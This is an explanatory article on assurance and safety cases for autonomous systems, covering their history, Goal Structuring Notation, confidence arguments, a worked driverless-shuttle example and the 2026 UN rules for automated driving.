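# Assurance cases for autonomous systems: safety arguments, confidence, and the diminishing returns of evidence

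## What an assurance case is and why autonomous systems need one

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Nuclear, chemical and offshore oil companies were early users, and the method has since spread to railways, medical devices, aircraft and self-driving vehicles. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation takes a safety-case approach, in which manufacturers have to demonstrate that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk.

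### Claims, argument and evidence

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides a case into claim, evidence and argument. A claim is a true-or-false statement that the developer wants to establish, such as "this robot is acceptably safe in this building". Evidence is what people have measured, analysed or observed about the system, such as test results, design analyses, code reviews and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It usually has several steps, in which evidence directly supports the narrowest claims and those claims support broader ones. These steps can be drawn as a network in graphical notations such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

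Suppose a company wants to run a small delivery robot along the corridors of an office. The top claim of its assurance case is that the robot is acceptably safe there. Two narrower claims support it, that the robot detects anything it might hit and that it can stop in time. Braking tests support the claim about stopping. The claim about detection rests on a trial in which the robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, picked up every wall and door on the route. The case then goes to an assessor, the person or body that judges whether it justifies its top claim. The assessor knows that the building also has translucent doors, which lidar may not detect. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, use doors like these to show how a coarse description of a robot's surroundings can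 hide a danger. The trial itself is sound, but the inference from "it detected the doors on the route" to "it detects doors" is weak, and the assessor can find that weakness quickly only if the company has written the inference down.

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, defines a safety case as a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The definition includes "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the case has to refer to some notion of tolerable risk. It includes "context" because almost anything is dangerous if used wrongly, even an ordinary house brick, which is Kelly's example.

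Kelly reviewed a number of industrial safety cases and found that many neglected the argument. They contained hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident) but very little on how these related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the reasoning. Kelly observes that a company's document titled "Safety Case" may not actually be one. In *Evidence of Assurance*, Weinstock and Lipson (2013) of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University make the same point for computer security. They hold that unstructured "piles" of evidence give no assurance, just as they do not win a lawsuit.

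Weinstock and Lipson take the comparison with a court further. The jury consists of the system's stakeholders, or of certifiers, regulators and outside experts who represent them. The burden of proof lies with the developer, and they quote a National Research Council report that treats software as "guilty until proven innocent". The strength of evidence depends on the claim it supports. If the claim is that John Doe was at the crime scene, a partial fingerprint from the scene that matches with 85% probability is much stronger evidence than a full print from ten miles away that matches with 99%, even though a full print is normally better. Similarly, a lack of reported security incidents may not show that a system is secure, because the system may be unable to detect attacks or nobody may have attacked it yet.

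The court analogy is limited because a court hears two opposing advocates, whereas the developer who wants approval normally writes the whole assurance case. Rushby worries about this because people tend to look for support for what they already believe, and the regulator may be the only outsider who reads a custom-built case. Most people who rely on the verdict, from the executives who decide on deployment to passengers and pedestrians, never see the case.

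### From prescribed rules to argued cases

For a long time, safety law prescribed specific precautions. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Britain then required at least two outlets for every seam. Such rules work against the kind of accident that prompted them, and Rushby, whose history this account follows, credits them with real gains. But they are based on past accidents, and a new technology can fail in ways that no one has yet investigated.

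Britain's nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its plant designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. The broader shift came in 1972, when a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. The idea became more urgent after a chemical accident at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and another released dioxin at Seveso in Italy. A European directive then required hazardous plants to produce a "safety report". Offshore oil stayed under the older approach until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole industry.

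Kelly argues that the operators involved in the Piper Alpha and Clapham rail disasters had failed to show that they had thought through the dangers systematically, even though they had safety standards and were not wholly ignorant of safety. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the introduction of safety cases offshore. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of the industry's other changes after Piper Alpha.

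These early cases were narratives. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit software into a narrative. They therefore required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. During the 1990s practitioners began to lay out such arguments as hierarchies of claims. This method could also be used to argue for security, reliability and other properties, and "assurance case" became the general term.

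The older checklist approach has a strong record in commercial aviation. DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs but gives no explicit argument for why meeting them makes software safe. Rushby reported in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, though investigators had traced some to faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover. This record comes from one kind of system built in one kind of way, so it is a weaker guide to systems that differ more from those, and driverless vehicles differ a lot. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the draft UN rules for these vehicles, which require a manufacturer to document a safety case, run a safety management system and monitor its vehicles after deployment. According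 to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on these measures than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

### What autonomy changes

Hawkins and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that can make decisions free from direct human control. Some of these systems are not new. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, one of a group of automated railways with good safety records. But physical barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls its trains' movements, while a car on a public street has no such protection.

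An autonomous vehicle has no driver to fall back on. A person driving from York to London makes countless decisions that nobody specified, using an understanding of the world that began in childhood. The vehicle has to make those decisions without that understanding. It also has to cope with faults such as loss of power or communications. These faults are familiar and have familiar remedies, but many of the remedies assume that somebody is there to apply them.

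Many of an autonomous system's decisions depend on machine learning, in which developers train a program on examples and never state the objective directly. Rushby notes that the top claim in a conventional software assurance case is usually that the program correctly implements its requirements. Machine learning undermines this approach because, for a task such as recognising pedestrians, nobody can write requirements that settle every case of what a pedestrian looks like. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify the "semantic gap". Because of this gap, a system can meet its specification and still do something its makers would have forbidden had they thought of it.

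Developers narrow the problem by restricting an automated system to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which it is designed to work. The safety case can then cover, say, motorways in daylight instead of driving in general. Choosing the ODD's level of detail is hard. If the ODD for a shuttle bus lists only "people", it may hide the difference between adults and children, which matters for safety, but distinguishing everything produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, even within a well-defined ODD. Developers will have built no specific protection against the scenarios they missed. The safety case must also cover unplanned exits from the ODD, for example when the weather worsens.

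The last difficulty is that the system and its surroundings change. Kelly points out that a safety case has to identify the version of the system it describes, but makers of self-driving vehicles update their software frequently. Strictly, each release is a different system from the one that was tested. Burton and McDermid add that the environment and society's expectations about risk also change, so an argument can go out of date even if the vehicle stays the same. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that the UN rules require monitoring and reporting in service, and these changes are one reason for that requirement.

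McDermid and colleagues would keep the established methods of safety engineering, such as looking for single points of failure and removing them. They think these methods need additions, and that the additions belong in the same safety case as everything else.

### Risk, probability and two kinds of uncertainty

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. For autonomous systems, Hawkins and colleagues describe hazardous scenarios as a combination of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. For example, a car might approach a crossing in glaring low sun and decide not to slow down. The developer aims to reduce the risk from all such scenarios to an acceptable level. In British practice, this often means "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which the cost of reducing the risk further would be out of proportion to the benefit.

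Acceptable risk is harder to define for an autonomous system than it may seem. People may judge a risk from an autonomous vehicle differently from the same risk from a human driver, so "as safe as a human" may not be the right standard. The system may also remove some dangers and introduce others, possibly to different people. Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to other research and assume that an acceptable one exists. A developer could therefore follow their guidance exactly and still have a top claim whose meaning is disputed.

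Sometimes the threshold is a number, such as the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that a system fails when it is called on to act. An emergency shutdown system with a pfd of 10⁻³ fails, on average, once every thousand demands. For a system that operates continuously, such as a car, a failure rate per hour or per mile is usually more natural.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, separate two kinds of uncertainty about such a number. The first is uncertainty in the world. It applies even to software, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will cause failure or when they will occur, and a probability of failure on demand (pfd) expresses that uncertainty. Software experts once denied this, since a program that fails on a certain input will fail on that input every time. The second is uncertainty in the assessment, since the tests may have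 been unrepresentative, an assumption may be false, or the reasoning may have a gap. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use the standard terms, aleatoric for uncertainty in the world and epistemic for uncertainty about it. For example, how many sensors will fail during a mission is an aleatoric question, while whether the evidence about those sensors is conclusive is an epistemic one.

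Bloomfield and colleagues put a number on the second kind by treating probability as a degree of belief. When an assessor is 90% confident that a pfd is below 10⁻³, the 10⁻³ is a limit on how often the system fails, and the 90% is how strongly the assessor believes the system stays below that limit. Some critics think the 90% gives false precision to a judgement.

Ignoring the assessor's doubt has a cost, however, which Bloomfield and colleagues work out. Let f(p) be the assessor's belief about the pfd, spread over its possible values p. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is then the average of those values, weighted by belief:

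P(failure on next demand) = ∫₀¹ p f(p) dp

Two assessors can agree that the most likely value of a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.003 and still differ in how often they should expect failures. If one is fairly sure, the weighted average of the pfd values they consider possible is 0.004. If the other has only about 67% confidence that the pfd is below 0.01, the average is 0.01, so they should expect failures two and a half times as often. A pfd cannot fall below zero but can be many times higher than the best guess, so being less sure mostly means allowing for higher values. The exact figures depend on the log-normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale) that Bloomfield and colleagues chose, but any similarly skewed distribution would show the same effect.

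More supporting evidence should narrow the spread, but it will rarely remove doubt altogether, and gathering it takes money and time. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a study group on computers in the British nuclear industry wanted to add a second principle alongside ALARP, that one should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in the truth of a safety claim. Regulators had not adopted it by 2007. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise describe a threshold that balances cost against confidence, and note that people often set it informally, if they state it at all. Anyone who has to approve an autonomous system must set this threshold, which means deciding how much confidence the case justifies and when more evidence is not worth gathering.

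## How a safety argument is built in Goal Structuring Notation

To judge how much confidence a safety case justifies, an assessor must first find the argument in it, and prose can make that hard. Kelly reproduces a passage from a real industrial safety case that refers the reader to one document for its assumptions and another for the hazard it discusses, then mentions operating limits that are not yet in place. Kelly accepts that clear prose can present an argument well, but not every engineer writes clearly, and the cross-references a safety case needs interrupt the reasoning. The biggest problem is that the developer, operator and regulator may each understand the argument differently without realising it.

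Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) sets out the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York created it in the early 1990s, drawing heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument. By 2003 engineers had used it on projects including the Eurofighter's avionics, the control systems of Rolls-Royce Trent engines and the London Underground's Jubilee line extension. The current definition is version 3 of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. The web page *Goal structuring notation*, from Adelard, which sells software for drawing these diagrams, also lists version 3 as the latest.

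### The elements and the two kinds of link

GSN has six core elements, plus a marker for unfinished work.

| Element | Shape | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, written as a true-or-false sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of how subgoals support a goal |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | A definition, or a reference to a document that explains a term |
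| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author relies on without supporting it |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for a goal or strategy |
| Undeveloped marker | Hollow diamond below a goal or strategy | A sign that the author has not yet argued this part |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. A SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs down from a goal to the subgoal, strategy or solution that supports it. The inference runs the other way, from the support up to the goal. SupportedBy arrows must never form a loop, because a claim could then support itself. An InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and runs sideways from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification.

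When a goal has several subgoals, the author asserts that together they are enough to establish it. SCSC treats the arrows from a goal to its subgoals as one indivisible inference, so the diagram does not show how much each subgoal contributes.

Strategies only explain the argument, so it should still be complete if every strategy is deleted from the diagram. SCSC compares them to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra. If an author puts a claim inside a strategy, there is nowhere to attach support for it, and readers can easily miss it.

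A justification applies only to the element it is attached to, while a context or assumption also applies to everything below that element. This saves repetition but can hide a change of meaning. Near the top of a diagram, "software" might mean all the software in a vehicle, but further down it might mean only the application software. The argument would then omit the operating system without anyone having decided to leave it out.

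### Building the argument for a driverless shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle around a university campus at up to 15 km/h, and the shuttle must not strike pedestrians. For the safety argument, SCSC recommends a six-step method from Kelly's doctoral thesis that starts with the top claim and works down to the evidence.

The first step is to state the goal, which the company words as "The risk of the shuttle striking a pedestrian on the campus loop is acceptably low". "The shuttle never strikes a pedestrian" would be too strong, since no vehicle can stop for someone who steps out half a metre in front of it. "The shuttle has lidar" would be what SCSC calls jumping ahead, because it gives a means of reducing the risk without claiming that the risk is low enough.

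In the second step, the author adds the context that readers need to interpret the goal, such as the shuttle's design and software version, its operational design domain (ODD), and who counts as a pedestrian. SCSC allows the author to leave a phrase like "acceptably safe" undefined at the top, on the grounds that the argument below shows what it means. However, an assessor with a stricter idea of acceptable risk could agree with everything below the top goal and still reject the goal itself. If the company and the regulator have agreed on a threshold, it is better to attach it as context.

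The third step is to choose a strategy, which should lead to claims that are easier to support than the original one. The company decides to argue hazard by hazard. Its log lists three hazards: the shuttle may fail to detect a pedestrian in plain view, it may detect one but stop too late, or someone may step out from behind a parked vehicle. The fourth step is to record what the strategy depends on. The company attaches the hazard log as context, along with an assumption that the log is complete and a justification for the strategy.

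In the fifth step, the author writes the subgoals that the strategy calls for, here one for each hazard. The author then repeats the same steps for each subgoal until it is specific enough to support directly with evidence, which the author cites in the sixth step.

Take the hazard of stopping too late. At a speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

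d = vt + v²/(2a)

A speed of 15 km/h is about 4.2 metres per second. If the delay is half a second and the shuttle slows by 2.5 metres per second every second, it travels 2.1 metres before braking and 3.5 metres while braking, or 5.6 metres in total. The company therefore claims that the shuttle stops within 6 metres of where it detects a pedestrian, and cites brake tests that measured this distance.

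That is enough if the shuttle detects people 12 metres ahead, but its sensors cannot see through a parked van. To reduce the hazard of someone stepping out, the company has the shuttle slow to 5 km/h beside parked vehicles, which cuts the calculated stopping distance to about 1.1 metres. Anyone who steps out closer than that is still at some risk.

In a drawing, the top goal would be a rectangle at the top of the page with its contexts on either side. The strategy would sit below it, with three branches leading down to circles that refer to evidence. The same diagram as an indented outline, with each element below the one it supports or explains, is:

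- Goal: The risk of the shuttle striking a pedestrian on the campus loop is acceptably low.
  - Context: Shuttle design, software release 4.2.
  - Context: ODD (campus loop, at most 15 km/h, daylight, no snow or ice).
  - Context: "Pedestrian" includes children and wheelchair users.
  - Strategy: Argument over each hazard in the hazard log.
    - Context: Hazard log, issue 3.
    - Assumption: The hazard log contains every credible way for the shuttle to strike a pedestrian.
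    - Justification: The campus safety procedure requires a separate argument for each hazard.
    - Goal: The risk of failing to detect a pedestrian in plain view is sufficiently low.
      - Goal: The shuttle detects pedestrians at least 12 m ahead.
        - Solution: Detection trial report, section 3.
      - Goal: A bumper sensor applies the brakes if the main sensors miss someone. (Undeveloped)
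    - Goal: The risk of stopping too late for a detected pedestrian is sufficiently low.
      - Goal: From 15 km/h, the shuttle stops within 6 m of detecting a pedestrian.
        - Solution: Brake test report, section 4.
    - Goal: The risk to pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles is sufficiently low.
      - Goal: The shuttle slows to 5 km/h beside parked vehicles.
        - Solution: Speed logs from the route trial.
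      - Goal: From 5 km/h, the shuttle stops within 1.5 m of detecting a pedestrian.
        - Solution: Brake test report, section 5.

The solutions cite sections of the brake test report because SCSC advises against citing whole documents when a section is enough. Each solution supports a single goal, so it is clear what the evidence is for.

The claim about the bumper sensor is undeveloped because the company has not finished testing the sensor. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) calls claims that still lack evidence "aspirational". They are useful early in a project because they show which evidence the developer plans to collect. But such a claim can become self-fulfilling if the tests are too narrow to disprove it, so the guidance calls for critical review and a search for counter-evidence.

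Suppose tests on wet roads show that the shuttle needs up to 8 metres to stop, rather than 6. The company has to change "6 m" to "8 m" and then check every claim above it. The claim about stopping in time could still hold, with a smaller margin, because 8 metres is less than 12. If rain also cut the detection range to 7 metres, the claim would fail, and the company would have to lower the speed or exclude rain from the ODD.

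An author can also work upwards from existing evidence, asking what each report shows and which broader claims it could support. Companies do this when they have run their tests before anyone asks for an assurance case. SCSC recommends this approach only for people experienced with GSN, and warns against citing evidence for claims it does not directly support.

### Modules and reusable patterns

The argument for a whole vehicle is far larger than this example, and several companies may write parts of it. GSN therefore lets authors divide an argument into modules. The brake supplier could write one module and make its claim about stopping distance public. The shuttle company would then cite that claim in its own diagram as an "away goal", which repeats the supplier's wording and names the module that contains the supporting argument.

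Two claims with the same wording can mean different things. The supplier may have shown that the shuttle stops within 6 metres with eight passengers on board, while the company plans to carry twelve. SCSC therefore has authors compare the contexts and assumptions behind the claims as well as the claims themselves. They can record the result in a "contract", which is a table or a separate module that sets out how one module supports another.

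Modules also let a supplier publish its claims and keep the reasoning behind them private. This protects intellectual property, but anyone who sees only the published claims has to take the reasoning on trust. Updates are also difficult if every module cites exact versions of the others, because one change can mean reissuing all of them. SCSC therefore suggests keeping a single index of the versions that belong together, which could save a lot of work for vehicles whose software changes often.

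A pattern is an argument with blanks to fill in. The shuttle's three branches could all come from one goal, "The risk from {hazard} is sufficiently low", with a solid ball on the arrow to show that the author should repeat the goal for each hazard. A hollow ball marks an optional part, and a solid diamond marks a choice, such as which of three supporting arguments to use. SCSC also expects a written description of where the pattern applies and what work remains after the author fills it in. Researchers have published patterns for many purposes, including machine learning.

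When the same structure recurs many times, authors can draw it once and put the details in a table. SCSC gives the example of an aircraft's fuel control software, which can contribute in several ways to each of two hazards, fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion. One diagram and a short table replace pages of near-identical boxes. However, a reader may not be able to tell whether an empty cell is intentional. Patterns can also encourage people to fill in the blanks without asking whether the argument suits their system.

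### Recording challenges and confidence

Version 3 added a "dialectic" extension, which lets authors and reviewers record challenges in the diagram. Engineers call these challenges defeaters, and each may dispute a claim, an item of evidence or a step of reasoning. A dashed arrow runs from the challenge to the element or link it disputes, and a cross marks anything it defeats.

A reviewer has to attach a challenge to the specific part of the argument in doubt. Suppose a reviewer notices that the shuttle's detection trial used only standing adults, although the context includes children and wheelchair users. The trial report is accurate, so the reviewer should challenge the link from the report to the claim about detecting pedestrians. Putting a cross on the report would wrongly suggest that its results were false. If the company then ran a trial with child dummies and wheelchairs, it could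 record the results as a challenge to the reviewer's challenge. If the new results defeated the reviewer's challenge, the cross on the link would be removed.

When nobody can answer a challenge, SCSC leaves experts to judge how much of the argument it weakens, because a goal that loses one of its supports may still have weaker support from the others. A finished diagram may keep some challenges as doubts that the developer has accepted. This gives the assessor a record of what people questioned, provided that somebody looked for problems.

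Safety arguments were also confusing because they often mixed reasons for thinking the system was safe with reasons for trusting the argument itself. For example, "the shuttle stops within 6 metres" is about the shuttle, while "the technicians calibrated the test equipment" is about the evidence. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed moving the reasons for trusting the argument into a separate confidence argument that accompanies the safety argument.

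GSN joins the two at assurance claim points, drawn as small black squares. A square on a SupportedBy link points to an argument that the support is adequate, and one on an InContextOf link points to an argument that the context is appropriate. An author can also put a square on a context or solution to point to an argument that the document cited there is trustworthy.

SCSC illustrates the difference with a hypothetical insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. The document might not be trustworthy, because a fault in the word processor could have corrupted it. The confidence argument is that nobody has reported such faults and that tests of the finished pump would probably reveal any error that mattered. The document might also not be appropriate, because a patient may have altered the pump so that it no longer matches its design. The response is that nobody has reported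 patients doing this and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect it. Both responses cover the evidence for the problem and how much harm it could do to the rest of the argument.

The shuttle's hazard log needs similar treatment. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* explains that an argument that a developer has dealt with all hazards needs a confidence argument for why people believe they have found them all. Instead of just assuming that the log is complete, the company could attach a claim point to it. The confidence argument might describe how two teams searched for hazards independently and compared their lists with incidents involving other shuttles. The assessor could examine this argument, though it could not prove that the log is complete.

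A claim point marks where the author has given reasons for confidence, but it does not measure that confidence. Those reasons rest on further claims and evidence that someone could also doubt. Eventually the author has to stop adding reasons, and the assessor has to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

### Claims-Argument-Evidence and the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) is the other widely used notation. Its claims and evidence are much like GSN's goals and solutions, and it differs mainly in its argument node. *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, a draft annex by the Object Management Group, defines this node as a rule that connects a claim to what people know or assume.

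In GSN, the shuttle's strategy, "Argument over each hazard in the hazard log", describes an approach. A CAE argument node would contain the reason the approach works, for example that the overall risk is acceptable if the log contains every credible hazard and their combined risk is low enough. Writing down this rule makes it clear that the company needs to show that the log is complete. It also reveals a gap in the diagram above, which has claims that each of the three risks is low but none about their total.

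GSN is more explicit than CAE about the conditions around a claim, with separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. CAE puts most of this supporting information in a single "other" shape outside the logical argument. A GSN author can also state the reason for an inference, in a justification or a confidence argument, but this is optional. Some projects use claim trees, which are simpler than either notation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes them as a simplified form of GSN.

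The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), published by the industry standards body Object Management Group, is mainly for software tools. It defines the kinds of data that make up an assurance case and how they relate, so that one program can read a case made in another. It also has its own graphical notation. Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3 (October 2023) as the formal version and version 2.4 (September 2026) as a beta.

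SACM makes the status of each statement explicit. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* maps goals, assumptions and justifications to a single type, the claim, which is labelled to show whether the author asserted it, assumed it or treated it as an axiom. An undeveloped goal becomes a claim that needs support. GSN uses the same SupportedBy arrow for an inference from one claim to another and for the support that evidence gives a claim, but SACM separates the two. It also separates the two kinds of GSN context, statements and references to documents. SACM's arrows run from the support to the conclusion, the reverse of GSN's.

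These distinctions help a program search a large case or find the claims that a change affects, but they would be tedious for someone reading a diagram on paper. The Object Management Group's draft annex recommends storing cases directly in SACM, but allows people to keep viewing them in GSN.

### How a well-drawn argument can still fail

A diagram can follow every rule of GSN and still present a bad argument. SCSC says that the notation only documents the author's assertions and does not make them true.

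The shuttle's hazard log might be incomplete. Suppose a child gets off at a stop and bends down to pick something up just in front of the shuttle, too low and too close for the main sensors to detect. The shuttle then pulls away. The log covers pedestrians in plain view and people who step out from behind parked vehicles, but not someone hidden by the front of the shuttle. The diagram still looks complete, because it includes every goal the strategy requires. Ten thousand more brake tests would strengthen a branch that was already sound, but they wouldn't protect this child. The untested bumper sensor might help, but nobody would know to test it for this case.

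A goal can also be too vague to support. If the company claimed that the shuttle stops "in a timely manner", the brake tests might support the claim on one reading and not on another. SCSC lists words that need a precise definition in a context, including "timely", "appropriate", "effective" and "normal". Grammar can also make a goal ambiguous. SCSC counts at least five correct interpretations of "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe". The shuttle's own subgoals use "sufficiently low", which would need a definition before an assessor could test those subgoals.

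Accurate evidence may still not support its claim. The shuttle's argument is about software release 4.2, so brake tests on release 4.1 would not support it unless the company showed that the update left braking unchanged. The reference to the report would look the same in the diagram, so an assessor would discover the problem only by opening the report. An argument may also leave out the steps that connect its evidence to a claim. If the company put the brake test report directly under the top goal, the argument would not explain why stopping within 6 metres makes the risk acceptable.

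These failures are hard to fix with better diagrams. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, identifies weaknesses in how people produce safety cases: they favour evidence that confirms their existing beliefs, write the case after the design is finished, or treat it as paperwork. Hawkins argues that improving the process would help more than creating new notations and tools.

### The dispute over formalising GSN

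GSN has strict rules for shapes and arrows, but the claims inside the shapes are in ordinary language. Software can therefore check a diagram for loops, disconnected parts and unsupported goals, but it cannot determine whether the subgoals establish the goal above them. Some researchers want to translate the claims into formal logic so that a program can check this too.

The best reason to write a safety argument in formal logic is that it forces authors to state premises they have left out. In an example from SCSC, someone concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph. The conclusion may be false, because the vehicle may be on a private road. In formal logic, it would not follow until the author added a premise that the road has a limit below 80 mph. Similarly, a formal version of the shuttle argument could not reach its top goal until the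 company stated that its hazard log was complete and that the combined risk was acceptable. Formal definitions would also stop a word like "software" from changing its meaning partway through the argument. When a premise changed, a program could find every conclusion that depended on it.

The opposing view is that logic cannot settle safety arguments. SCSC describes them as generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. Someone can always think of another exception, and SCSC warns against "chasing an unattainable deductive argument". Adding premises until the conclusion follows only moves the doubt into premises such as "the hazard log is complete", which is still a matter of judgement.

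Formal logic would also make the argument unreadable to many of the people who need to read it. Kelly reports that the main benefit for companies using GSN was that developers, assessors and regulators understood the argument better, which helped them agree on its approach sooner. That report is based on users' experience, not a controlled comparison, but a notation that only logicians can read would probably lose much of this benefit.

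The SCSC standard calls the arguments inductive, but it also says that true subgoals are sufficient to establish that the goal above them is true, which sounds like deduction. One way to reconcile these statements is to read each SupportedBy arrow as the author's assertion that the support is sufficient, which others can dispute.

Formal checking seems worthwhile where it takes little effort, and especially for finding missing premises. It would help less with the shuttle's other problems. A program could require the company to state that its hazard log is complete, but it could not check that statement against real hazards, such as the child in front of the shuttle. It could catch the outdated brake tests only if someone had recorded the software version in a form it could compare.

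## Safety arguments for self-driving vehicles and learned components

The safety argument for the campus shuttle depended on what "acceptably low" meant in its top goal. Makers of self-driving cars face a harder version of this problem, because a large fleet on public roads will hurt some people however good it is. Three versions of the top claim are common: the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, it is safer than human drivers by a stated measure, or it drives at least as safely as a careful and competent person. The choice matters because a vehicle can satisfy one of these claims and fail another.

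### What the top claim says

ISO 26262, the main standard on electrical and electronic faults in cars, defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". A risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the circumstances. The definition can cover every kind of danger, including ones that no human driver creates, such as a faulty software update that reaches ten thousand cars overnight. But it sets no threshold, so the developer has to propose one and defend it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) suggests deriving the threshold from the performance of an existing system, from established standards or from the views of experts and users, though these sources may well disagree.

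A safety case can use human drivers as a numerical benchmark. For example, a company might claim that its cars cause fewer injuries per million miles than people driving on the same roads. Supporting this claim takes a great many miles of driving, and even a perfectly measured overall rate wouldn't show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city kill eight car occupants and two cyclists a year, and the self-driving cars that replace them kill one occupant and four cyclists. The cars beat the benchmark because total deaths have halved, but twice as many cyclists die. The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it without being safer than a sober, alert driver.

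The "careful and competent driver" standard excludes those people. The UK Government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* divides the standard into five themes: vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Applying the standard to a particular vehicle is harder, and in May 2026 Britain proposed that UN guidance should tell manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), allows both "reference driver" and "behaviour-based" approaches.

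A reference driver is a model of a person, with a set reaction time and braking force. Suppose it reacts in 1.2 seconds and slows by 7 metres per second every second. By the shuttle's stopping formula, it needs about 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h, while a self-driving car with the same braking and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds needs only 18. If a child steps out 25 metres ahead, the reference driver hits the child, but the car could stop in time. If the car brakes late and hits the child too, it still meets the benchmark because it has done no worse than the reference driver. Under a behaviour-based approach, assessors would consider whether the car should already have slowed down, for instance because it was passing a school. However, nobody can write down everything a careful driver does, and human driving is a poor guide to problems that people don't have, such as a corrupted map.

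Regulators have tended to combine two of the claims. The UN draft of January 2026 requires an automated driving system to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a careful, competent person, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This seems better than either claim alone. The driver standard makes it harder for a manufacturer to define "unreasonable" so that its own cars pass, and the risk standard covers equipment faults and collisions that only a machine could have avoided. Neither standard gives the assessor a specific threshold for passing. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft has no single performance metric, so the manufacturer has to choose measures and justify them in its safety case.

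### Where regulators require a safety case

In June 2026, the UN forum voted on two documents with different legal effects, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The first, now numbered UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The second, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country may choose to turn into law. Under both, a government authority or designated assessor reviews the manufacturer's safety case.

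The binding regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and take effect the same day.

Its text is also still changing. In October, GlobalAutoRegs listed a British paper that found requirements with no provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirements. Either mismatch would leave an assessor unsure what to check. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a list of laws and standards compiled with the help of language models, Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States jointly asked in November for authority to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January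 2029.

The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, which require manufacturers to supply documentation showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks, in addition to passing performance tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026.

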